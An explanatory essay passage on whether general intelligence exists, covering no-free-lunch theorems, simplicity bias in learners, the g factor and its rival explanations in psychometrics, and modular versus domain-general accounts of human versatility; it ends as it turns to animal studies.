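LeCun's other theoretical argument, which he makes to Manyika, is that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently because of the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert proved the best-known version for learning from examples in 1996.

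Suppose a subject consists of three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight possible answer keys. A learner sees the first two answers and has to guess the third. Whatever the first two are, two keys still fit, one with yes for the third question and one with no. If all eight keys are equally likely, every learner has a 50% chance of guessing right.

Compare a "repeater", which guesses that the third answer will be the same as the second, with a "switcher", which guesses the opposite. Each is right for four of the eight keys. Now suppose that simple keys are more common, and count a key as simpler the less often its answers change:

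| Answer key | Changes | Weight | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 4 | repeater |
| no, no, no | 0 | 4 | repeater |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 2 | repeater |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | 2 | repeater |
| yes, yes, no | 1 | 2 | switcher |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 2 | switcher |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | 1 | switcher |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 1 | switcher |

The repeater is right for keys with a combined weight of 12 out of 18, or 67%, and the switcher is right for the remaining 33%. The repeater therefore has the better inductive bias for this world, meaning the assumptions a learner makes about a problem before it sees data.

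*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from such results that every notion of general learning depends on a choice of tasks. That is correct, but the chosen tasks could still cover a very wide range.

Experience also cannot supply a learner's first assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature has an inborn rule that turns any number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. The creatures face one number each day, and only those whose rule returns it unchanged survive. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. But if every possible rule was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 gets a new number right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. More would survive if simple rules had been more common at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution began with such a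 bias toward simplicity, because molecules form simple computing machines more often than complicated ones.

### Shared structure in real problems

Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorem but think it has little bearing on real learning. Nearly all possible datasets, counted equally, are patternless, and nobody can learn anything from them. Real datasets have patterns, so short programs can reproduce them. If this is true across different fields, one learner that prefers simplicity could do well in many of them.

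To test this, they trained a type of neural network designed for images on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into an image, with one pixel for each entry. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the network's assumptions about images were useless or harmful. The network still predicted new cases well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of its solutions explained most of its performance.

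They also measured how likely GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, was to produce various number sequences. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training data, so they tried GPT-2, an earlier model, with random settings and no training. It too was biased toward simple, repetitive sequences.

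The image network provides the stronger evidence, because it succeeded on real data of a kind it was not built for. But people collect data where they expect to find patterns. The experiments therefore suggest only that the problems people care about share structure. Those are a small subset of all possible problems, though they may be the ones that matter.

As with Legg and Hutter's weights, what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. In the example with three questions, someone could define a key as simpler the more often its answers change. This reverses the weights and makes the switcher right 67% of the time. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that no known theorem connects any language-dependent notion of simplicity to success on new data. A preference for simplicity works only if the world is simple in the relevant language, which is an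 assumption.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to the information and tools a learner already has. They prove that an ideal learner of this kind, with unlimited computing power, can do worse than a rival by at most the amount of extra information about the data already in the rival's code, plus a fixed constant. A specialist's advantage in prediction would then be limited to the information it started with. But no computer can run the ideal learner, and a real specialist can also save time.

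The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so in principle a player has nothing to learn from examples. The difficulty is finding that move in the time available, and people lack the speed and memory to search for it, as LeCun says. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns a different problem, in which the available data leave the answer open. People could therefore lose at chess to a $30 gadget even if they had excellent assumptions for learning.

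LeCun also tells a story about the General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s on the principle that one can solve any problem by searching for a solution and checking it. The search takes far too long for most interesting problems. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and about 60 million billion for 20 cities. Specialists face the same growth in the number of possibilities, although they can use shortcuts that suit their particular problems.

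One system could also keep many specialist models and choose among them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if 100 million models were tested on 20,000 examples, the best scorer's test accuracy would almost certainly exceed its true accuracy by less than 3.4 percentage points. Choosing a specialist therefore takes little data, though training 100 million of them would be extremely expensive.

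### What the dispute is about

Much of the dispute is about the word "general". LeCun tells Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Hassabis concedes that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from. A commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that machines surpassing humans in every domain of human intelligence would meet most people's definition of AGI. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that both LeCun and Hassabis doubted large language models were a path to human-level intelligence. They differ more on timing. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years, whereas LeCun has called predictions of AGI in a year or two delusional.

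Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They favour learning from unlabelled data and building internal models of the world, but they do not require any particular design.

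This goal is very demanding. Most people would call a system that met it general, and such a system would satisfy the last step of Soares's argument. The proposed measure also needs more work, because Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined, and measuring speed alone would favour a system whose developers had built in the answers. Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge and experience for this second reason.

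The substantive question is how wide a range of tasks one system can learn with a realistic amount of data and computing power. If tasks share a lot of structure, each new one should take less data and computing power to learn than the last, but if they mostly compete for the system's capacity, performance should fall by increasing amounts as tasks are added. Researchers could compare a specialist with a broad system that had the same total data and computing power, first on the specialist's own task and then on a task new to both. Goldfeder and colleagues would expect the specialist to win on its own task. Goldblum and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the broad system to do better on the new one, provided it shares structure with tasks the system has already learned.

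## The general factor in human test scores

If problems in different domains share structure, or call on the same abilities, people who are good at one kind should tend to be good at others, and they are. For example, people who know many words tend to be better than average at working out how a shape would look when rotated, though the two tasks seem to have little in common. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* (2023) notes that researchers have replicated it many times across cultures and populations.

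A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. If two tests correlate at 1, one score predicts the other perfectly, while at 0, knowing one score doesn't help estimate the other.

### Spearman's correlations

The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), studied boys at a preparatory school for Harrow. He ranked them by their examination results, adjusted for age, and tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear. He also obtained a ranking of their musical ability. These are the correlations for the 22 boys who took music lessons:

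| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive, and they mostly get smaller from left to right and from top to bottom. A single common factor would produce this pattern. If it were the only thing two subjects shared, their correlation would be the product of each subject's correlation with the factor. The Classics figure should then be the same multiple of the French figure in every column that has both. The actual multiples are 1.16, 1.04, 1.02 and 1.11, which are close to one another for so few boys.

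Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities all depend on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", leaving open whether there was one cause or several. He was less cautious about pitch and the other senses, concluding that what they had in common coincided completely with what the school subjects had in common. He based this on correlations he had corrected for measurement error. Two of the corrected figures were 1.01 and 1.04, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. He averaged them with results from another method and got 1.00.

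### How to extract a factor

To see how factor analysis finds a dimension such as the general factor, *g*, suppose many people take four tests, and the scores on every pair of tests correlate at 0.5. If we rescale each test's scores to have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, the total variance of the four tests is 4.

Now look for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Since the tests are all alike here, each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the sum has two parts:

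- The four tests' own variances contribute 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1.
- The correlations contribute 12 × ¼ × 0.5 = 1.5, because each of the six pairs counts twice.

The total, 2.5, is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table. One dimension therefore accounts for 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5% of the variance, and the other three account for 12.5% each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each dimension would account for 25%.

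Strictly speaking, this calculation is a principal component analysis. Factor analysis first excludes the variance specific to each test, including measurement error. In the example, each test's correlation with the factor, called its loading, is then 0.71, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, and the factor accounts for 50% of the variance.

Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, one can extract a general factor on which every test loads positively. Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that this is a mathematical necessity, not an additional discovery. So *g* restates the positive manifold more compactly, but the correlations still need an explanation.

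Tests of working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) also have a positive manifold, even though the psychologists who designed them never required the tests to correlate with one another. This suggests that test makers don't create the correlations by normally keeping only the questions that correlate positively with the rest of a test.

### Broad abilities and the general factor

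Kovacs and Conway (2019) cite estimates that *g* usually accounts for about 40% or 50% of the variance in large and varied sets of tests. They also report that the general factors extracted from different sets of tests are statistically identical when the sets are varied enough.

Spearman's original model, with one general factor and a factor specific to each test, was too simple. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone proposed several independent abilities instead, but these also turned out to correlate. John Carroll later reviewed a large number of factor analyses and arranged the results in three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as visual processing in the middle, and *g* at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten components of AGI from a later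 model based on this one.

Among the broad abilities, *g* is closest to fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. In studies that Kovacs and Conway review, the two correlate at 0.93 or higher. This is suggestive because fluid reasoning is also the broad ability most like the flexible problem solving in Soares's argument. However, the general factor is weaker among people with high scores, whose abilities correlate less with one another.

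### What g predicts

Scores on general intelligence tests correlate at roughly 0.5 with school grades. For job performance, published estimates run from about 0.3 to 0.5. These estimates differ partly because employers only see how well the people they hired perform, and researchers disagree about how to correct for the applicants who weren't hired.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25% and 0.3 to only 9%. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that about two-thirds of the people in the top half on the test are also in the top half for grades. With 0.3 it is about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. This is a good deal of information from one test that takes an hour or two, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

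A summary can also predict well without being a cause. Kovacs and Conway compare *g* to socioeconomic status, an index that combines measures such as income and education. The index is useful for prediction, but nobody has a high income because of their high socioeconomic status.

### Sampling

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a single cause. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

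A very small version has three elements and three tests. Test A uses elements 1 and 2, test B uses 2 and 3, and test C uses 1 and 3. A person's score on a test is the sum of their abilities on its two elements, and ability on one element is unrelated to ability on the others. Any two tests share one of their two elements, so they correlate at 0.5. There is a strong general factor, although no element contributes to all three tests.

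Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 of the 500 elements each one uses, so their expected correlation is 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5. Four such tests would produce the table in the earlier example, including the eigenvalue of 2.5. Each test would also correlate at 0.71 with the total of all 1,000 elements, which is also its loading on the common factor. In this model, a person with a high *g* has many good elements, and two people with the same *g* can have quite different ones.

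The model explains why general factors from different sets of tests agree, since any large and varied set draws on most of the elements. It also explains why complicated tests tend to have higher loadings. A test that used 80% of the elements would correlate with the total at 0.89, compared with 0.45 for a test that used 20%.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both defended *g*, raised three objections, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues summarise in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). First, some very narrow tests also have high *g* loadings. Second, repeating digits forwards and backwards are obviously related tasks but correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly. Third, brain damage can impair one ability and spare others, whereas damage to widely shared elements should impair many at once.

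The last objection also applies to *g*. Kovacs and Conway argue that if a person used the same general ability for vocabulary and for mental rotation, an injury could not ruin one and leave the other intact. A defender of *g* can answer that the injury affected a more specific ability lower in the hierarchy, but a defender of sampling could say something similar about elements that few tests use. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) are unsure whether the findings behind the other two objections are robust.

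### Mutualism

In Thomson's model, test scores correlate because each test measures many elements at once, and the correlations would disappear if someone could measure each element separately. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities instead start out unrelated and come to correlate because they help each other grow. For instance, a child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words.

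The model comes from ecology. Suppose biologists measured many small lakes and found that those with clearer water also had more kinds of fish and plants. They could extract a general factor of lake quality without assuming that good lakes had more of a single underlying substance, because the species and the water affect one another.

For each ability *i*, van der Maas and colleagues use this growth equation:

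dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the present level of the ability, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ is its growth rate.
- Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, given the person's biological resources.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much another ability, *j*, helps it. The sum (Σ) runs over all the other abilities.

The first half of the equation describes growth without help. An ability grows slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off as it approaches its limit. The second half adds the help it gets from the other abilities, which is larger when those abilities are further developed. Growth stops when

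xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on all the others.

In the main simulation, 1,000 imaginary people each had 16 abilities. Each person's 16 limits were independent random numbers with an average of 3, and Mᵢⱼ was 0.05 for every pair of abilities in every person. With these settings the average ability levels off at 12 instead of 3. Solving the equations for this case gives

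final level = 0.95 × (own limit + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits)

Raising one of a person's limits by 1 therefore raises the corresponding ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. All 16 abilities depend on the sum of the limits, so they correlate at 0.51, and the simulation produced correlations close to 0.5 and a single dominant factor. When van der Maas and colleagues set the Mᵢⱼ to zero, the correlations vanished. When they kept the Mᵢⱼ at zero but let the limits correlate at 0.5, as they would if they had a single cause, the resulting table was much the same as with mutualism.

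The positive manifold still appeared when abilities did not all help each other equally, even when some slightly hindered others. When abilities helped others in their own group of four more than they helped the rest, the simulation produced four broad factors with a general one above them, much as in Carroll's hierarchy.

### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway's theory is similar to Thomson's, but it is more recent and more specific about what tests share. They think most of the overlap comes from executive processes, which keep a person's attention on a goal, update what is in mind and suppress distractions or tempting wrong answers.

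In one example, the test-taker sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and must choose the next from 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people immediately think of 16, which is not an option. They have to suppress that answer and look for another rule, such as differences that grow by two each time, which gives 14. A verbal or visual puzzle may also require people to suppress their first answer.

Memory tests provide some of the evidence. Remembering a list of words mostly requires storage. Reading sentences aloud while remembering the last word of each also requires control of attention. Verbal and spatial tests that require both correlate more strongly with each other than simple verbal and spatial memory tests do, and they predict intelligence scores better.

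Thomson's elements add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In process overlap theory this is true only within a domain. Across domains the chances of success multiply, because a person has to get past each obstacle to answer correctly. Suppose Anna has a 95% chance of meeting the executive demands of a question, and Ben has a 40% chance. Both would otherwise get 90% of verbal questions and 50% of spatial questions right:

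| | Verbal questions | Spatial questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.95 × 0.9 = 86% | 0.95 × 0.5 = 48% | 38 points |
| Ben | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 16 points |

Ben's executive processes are a bottleneck that lowers both his scores and hides most of the difference between his verbal and spatial skills. Such bottlenecks would explain why abilities correlate more strongly among people with low scores. They may also explain why people's slowest responses on a reaction-time test predict *g* better than their fastest, since slow responses often come from lapses of attention.

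This theory proposes several executive processes rather than a single executive, and Kovacs and Conway borrow Alan Baddeley's term for them, an "executive committee". Tests of different executive processes often correlate only weakly with one another, and no process has to take part in every test. The theory does include mechanisms that work on many kinds of problems, so rejecting *g* as a single cause does not mean thinking that the mind consists only of specialized mechanisms.

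### The case for g as a real cause

Many researchers are unpersuaded by these alternatives. In *Binet's Error*, Anderson (2017) describes a consensus among specialists in mental testing that *g* is a real phenomenon of human intelligence. But he thinks that test scores alone cannot establish what *g* is, and that a theory of *g* has to identify the mental mechanism behind it.

His own candidate is the speed at which people process information. In an inspection-time task, two lines appear for a fraction of a second before another image covers them, and the participant says which line was longer. The experimenter varies the exposure time to find the shortest at which the participant is usually right. Comparing two lines takes little knowledge or reasoning, yet people who need less time tend to have higher IQs, with a correlation of about 0.5 in strength. If everyone's mind ran roughly the same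 program, faster processing would help with every task.

This is impressive for such a simple task, but it accounts for only 25% of the variance in IQ. Some critics also suspect that people with higher IQs just find better strategies for the task. Researchers have proposed several other single causes, including brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells, but none is generally accepted.

In a commentary published alongside Kovacs and Conway's article, Linda Gottfredson replied that they were attacking a view that leading defenders of *g* do not hold. Jensen had already written that *g* is not a mental process like learning or memory. He thought it reflected something, such as speed, that affects how well all such processes run. Gottfredson also emphasised that the effects of *g* grow consistently with task complexity, in everyday life and work as well as in tests. Her point about Jensen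 seems right, and it makes *g* easier to defend. But it also makes *g* less useful for arguing that people solve all their problems with one mechanism, because a property shared by many mechanisms, such as speed, is not itself a mechanism for solving problems.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Correlations from a single round of testing cannot settle the matter, since all these models can produce the same table. The models differ more in what should happen when someone changes the tests or the people:

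| Explanation | If tests measured each process separately | If training improved one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Correlations remain | Others improve only if the training changed the cause |
| Sampling | Correlations disappear | Tests that share the trained elements improve |
| Mutualism | Correlations remain | Others improve slightly, after a delay |
| Process overlap | Correlations mostly disappear | Many tests improve if the training strengthened an executive process |

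Skills usually transfer only weakly, and mostly to closely related abilities. Hardly anyone holds a theory that predicts practising one task will noticeably improve all the others, so weak transfer counts against few existing theories. A defender of *g* can say that the training did not change *g*, the common cause. The 2006 mutualism paper also predicts little benefit from training a single ability, even one that correlates highly with *g*, because each ability improves each of the others only slightly.

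Average test scores have risen over the generations, but much more on some tests than on others. Kovacs and Conway cite gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on tests of fluid reasoning, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. An increase in one common cause should have raised scores on all of these tests. Some defenders of *g* accept this and conclude that the rise has nothing to do with *g*. If they are right, reasoning scores can improve a great deal without any increase in *g*.

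The most direct evidence for mutualism comes from following people over time. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Rogier Kievit and others studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a model with a single general factor or one based on investment theory, in which people build up knowledge by applying their reasoning ability.

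Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. They also simulated data to check that a study of this size could have favoured the other models if those had been true. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (2024) reports that growth in one mathematical skill also seems to improve another. But Kievit's studies were observational, so good teaching or a stimulating home might have improved both vocabulary and reasoning. The studies also covered only these two abilities, which are a small part of the positive manifold.

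Gilles Gignac objected to mutualism, arguing that *g* is already as strong at age three as it is later, whereas correlations that build up during development should start out weak. Van der Maas and colleagues dispute his reasoning. In one of their 2006 simulations, where abilities boosted each other's growth slightly more, the general factor reached full strength before the abilities had grown much. This answers Gignac's objection but makes the theory harder to test, because they wrote in the same paper that a strong general factor in infancy would be a problem for it.

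Defenders of *g* have a better argument from genetics. In twin studies, genetic differences account for between 50% and 80% of the variation in test scores, and genes tend to have the most influence on the tests with the highest loadings on *g*. Mutualism can explain part of this. If genes affect the limits in the growth equation, a gene that raised only one limit would still have a small effect on every ability. But to reproduce the link between loadings and genetic influence, van der Maas and colleagues had to assume that the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09. They admit that this assumption undermines their model's aim of doing without a common source.

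The explanations may all be partly true. The 2017 paper by van der Maas and colleagues combines mutual help, overlap between tests, the influence of the environment and a few especially central abilities such as working memory. This mixture seems more likely than any single explanation, though it is also harder to refute. A measurable property of people that correlated almost perfectly with *g* would be strong evidence for a single cause, but so far nobody has found one.

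### Differences between people and shared capacities

If someone did find it, the result would explain why some people do better than others on many tests, but Soares's argument begins from the ability to master new domains, which nearly all people have. As with the species of exact copies, an ability that everyone had to the same degree would not contribute to any correlation, however important it was. If people differed only in unrelated specific skills, there would be no general factor, even if they all used the same powerful mechanism for every problem.

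Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with a visual puzzle in which the solver has to notice that triangles come in three colours. Nobody can solve it reliably without telling the colours apart. Yet among people with normal colour vision, differences in colour vision would explain almost none of the differences in scores, because everyone sees the colours well enough. In a group with varying degrees of colour blindness, colour vision could become one of the main things the puzzle measures. The puzzle requires the same abilities in both groups, but a factor analysis would give different results. Jensen also wrote that a process can be discovered by observing one person, but "a factor could be discovered only by observing a number of persons".

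Anderson argues that adults differ in intelligence mainly because of processing speed, while children get better at solving problems mainly because their executive processes develop. If so, even a complete explanation of *g* would leave out much of how a child becomes an adult who can learn law or surgery.

The human general factor is therefore weak evidence for or against a general capacity that people share. It would be a mistake to infer such a capacity from the positive manifold, or to deny it because abilities correlate less among high scorers. The same caution applies to general factors in animals and AI models. To find out whether people share such a capacity, researchers have to study how individual minds handle unfamiliar problems, and what humans can do that other species cannot.

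## Modules, general mechanisms and culture as sources of human versatility

Researchers have three main explanations for why humans can do things that chimpanzees can't, such as practise law or build rockets. Humans may have more or better specialised modules. They may have a more powerful domain-general mechanism, which works on problems of many kinds. Or they may owe much of their versatility to culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation acquires from earlier ones. These explanations can all be partly true, so the dispute is mostly about how much each factor contributes.

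### Modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic description of modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik's summary in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) describes a module as handling one domain, working fast and automatically, and developing reliably without explicit learning. A module is also "encapsulated", meaning that it cannot use knowledge held elsewhere in the mind. Optical illusions are the standard example. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, even to someone who has just measured them.

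Fodor thought that the systems for perception and language were modular, but that the central systems, which people use to form beliefs and make plans, were not, because any fact can turn out to be relevant to any question. For example, researchers found signs of an enormous solar storm from the year 774 or 775 by measuring radioactive carbon in tree rings. An astronomy module limited to its own store of information could not have used that evidence. Fodor doubted that science would explain the central systems any time soon, so his theory leaves the part of the mind that matters most for law and rocketry unexplained.

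Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that the mind consists mostly of modules, each shaped by natural selection to solve a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly, such as finding a mate or catching cheats.

Their best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, and usually no more than about a quarter of people get it. In another version, the cards describe four customers in a bar as "beer", "cola", "25 years old" and "16 years old", and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people immediately check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, though the logic is the same. Cosmides concluded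 that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats. But Dan Sperber and others later got many people to solve versions that had nothing to do with cheating, by making the rule-breaking case easier to think of. The puzzle therefore shows that people reason much better about some subjects than others, which is a problem for the idea of a pure all-purpose reasoner, but it is weaker evidence for an inborn cheat detector.

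### The problem of too many options

Cosmides and Tooby also argued that a mechanism without knowledge of its domain would face too many options. An animal that can do any of 20 things each minute has about 10 trillion possible plans for the next ten minutes, nearly all of them useless. If some knowledge about food leaves only two actions worth considering each minute, the number of plans falls to 1,024. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that general mechanisms achieve generality "only at the price of broad ineptitude".

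Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, quote this remark and disagree with it. They accept that humans could not have evolved only as general problem solvers, because such a creature could not tell which problems to solve or when it had solved one. They think evolved motives provide this information. A hungry child has a definite problem and knows it is solved when the hunger ends. But hunger does not determine how to solve it, so the child can call a parent, imitate someone who is eating or work out a plan.

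This seems to be only a partial answer. The child can tell from its hunger whether a plan has succeeded, but not which of the 10 trillion plans to try. Chiappe and MacDonald add that the child can repeat what worked before, but that doesn't help the first time.

Burkart and colleagues explain more about where this guidance comes from. Some of it is inborn. For instance, animals readily learn to associate a taste, but not a sound, with later nausea. Much of it can also come from other animals. A young ape that follows its mother and eats what she eats is choosing from a small set of foods, which are probably good choices because she has survived to adulthood eating them. A tendency to copy one's mother works equally well for food, predators and sleeping places, so it is far less specialised than a module for any of them.

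The argument about options is therefore a good one against a mind with no built-in assumptions, and the no-free-lunch theorem also counts against such a mind. But the argument about options doesn't show that the assumptions have to be built into a separate module for each problem.

### Skills that no ancestor had

Soares rejected the purely modular view because people master domains that were foreign to their ancestors. Chiappe and MacDonald give a more careful version of this argument. A module in Fodor's sense turns certain inputs into certain outputs because that pairing helped in the past. A new problem has no such history, so there can be no module for it. Since people do solve new problems, they must also have other kinds of mechanisms, and Chiappe and MacDonald suggest working memory and reasoning by analogy.

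They think some other animals also have such mechanisms. The biologist Bernd Heinrich tested ravens by hanging meat from a perch on a long string. To get the meat, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot, and repeat this several times. Each movement may be inborn, but the sequence was new. Some ravens found it suddenly, without gradual trial and error, while others never did.

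A defender of modules can accept all this, as Pinker does for human hunters who combine old ideas about animals and physics. But something then has to select and order the old parts across domains, much like the coordinator in a team of AI agents. Many modular theories now include such a control process. According to Burkart and colleagues, the philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that most modules are specialised learning systems. If modules are defined this loosely, a mind could consist entirely of them and still have general intelligence. But modules would then lose much of their appeal, which was that they offered quick, ready-made solutions to old problems.

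Practice can also produce skills that look just like modules. Reading is only about 5,000 years old, so nobody has evolved a mechanism for it. Yet a practised reader who sees the word "red" in blue ink cannot help reading it, and so takes longer to name the colour of the ink. Burkart and colleagues call such automatic skills secondary modules, and call those that evolved primary modules. They suggest telling the two apart by how skills vary among genetically similar groups. For example, chimpanzees see a stick as a possible tool only if they come from a community that uses tools, so they must learn to see it that way.

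Fast, effortless performance in a domain is therefore poor evidence that evolution prepared people for it. A chess master's skill at quickly spotting a good move, or a lawyer's at spotting a bad contract, more likely comes from some broader ability to learn. The argument from new skills does show that humans have such an ability, though it could consist of several mechanisms.

Cosmides and Tooby doubted that such an ability could evolve, because natural selection can respond only to conditions that recur over many generations. Chiappe and MacDonald answer, in effect, that unpredictability itself recurred. Over the past million years, Europe has switched repeatedly between moist forest and cold, dry steppe, with some large swings in climate taking only decades. A mechanism for coping with new conditions could have been useful many times, even though the conditions differed each time.

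One objection to the climate explanation is that many other species lived through the same climate without becoming anything like humans. Burkart and colleagues think this is because a large brain uses a lot of energy and slows growth. Nearly any animal would benefit from being slightly cleverer, but only species whose adults have a good chance of surviving for a long time can sustain a large brain.

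### Content and architecture

The economist Robin Hanson holds a view similar to the modular one, but his does not require the specialised parts to be inborn. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. Hanson argued that a capable mind gets most of its ability from content, meaning a huge stock of facts, methods and habits that are each useful in a limited range of cases. He thought architecture, the overall design that stores and uses the content, mattered much less. If he is right, AI should improve gradually as many people and firms add to the stock, and no single insight is likely to put one project far ahead.

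Hanson drew on the experience of Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher whose program Eurisko searched for new rules of thumb. Lenat came to believe that programs learned slowly mainly because they started with so little knowledge. He therefore started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until it had enough to learn on its own.

Yudkowsky thought this was backwards. He argued that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, and that fairly small improvements let humans acquire vastly more content. A machine with a good enough architecture would likewise acquire its own content from the world, possibly very quickly.

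Yudkowsky and Hanson both later claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned entirely by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for the importance of architecture, since the program hadn't needed centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that a simple method can do very well in one simple domain, but that tools this powerful across a wide range of domains are rare. His reply was fair for Go, but language models have since given less support to both positions. Their architecture is simple compared with the range of things they can do, and nobody entered their knowledge by hand, contrary to Lenat's plan. But they got most of that knowledge from a vast amount of human writing, and would be of little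 use without it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree partly about where content comes from, but their views on this are easier to combine than they appeared in the debate. As Hanson would expect, a person needs a great deal of specific knowledge to be a surgeon, but Yudkowsky's view fits the fact that a chimpanzee given the same lectures as a medical student would not acquire that knowledge.

### The argument from evolutionary time

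In the same dispute, Soares infers from the short history of the genus *Homo* that the human improvements in architecture were few, and so that the list of key insights is short. That history spans 2.8 million years, or 112,000 generations at 25 years each. Vertebrates have had brains for about 500 million years, so *Homo* has existed for less than 1% of that time. Counting from the split with chimpanzees, usually put at six or seven million years ago, raises the share to barely more than 1%. It is therefore reasonable to think that whatever separates humans from chimpanzees is not extremely complicated.

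The step from there to the short list is mistaken because it treats the difference between two brains as if it were the whole of one. The human brain has about three times as many nerve cells as a chimpanzee's. If the cells that give rise to nerve cells all divided one extra time during development, the number of nerve cells would double, and two extra divisions would quadruple it. A small genetic change in developmental timing could therefore account for much of the difference in size. Someone who discovered this change would know how to enlarge a chimpanzee brain, but not how to make one in the first place.

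Humans also share a substantial set of abilities with other primates. Seed and Tomasello (2010) write that nearly everyone in the field agrees that all primates perceive the same basic world of objects arranged in space, and recognise at least some categories and quantities. In their account, uniquely human skills evolved recently on top of these abilities. Soares's answer is that much of the foundation goes back to a mouse-sized ancestor. This shows that the foundation is old, but by his own reasoning it could also be very complicated, because natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to work on it.

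Engineers would not necessarily need as long as evolution did, since they can let a program learn things from data that nobody knows how to write down. The argument from time is most useful as a warning that, if a machine already had something like the shared foundation, a few further changes might be enough to take it from the abilities of an ape to those of a human. The history of *Homo* doesn't show how hard that foundation is to build.

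### General factors in animals

If humans have a domain-general mechanism and inherited most of their minds from other primates, other animals should have some version of it. Researchers have mostly looked for it by searching for a general factor. They do this either among individuals of one species, as in human testing, or among the average scores of different species. Burkart and colleagues review both kinds of study, including these:

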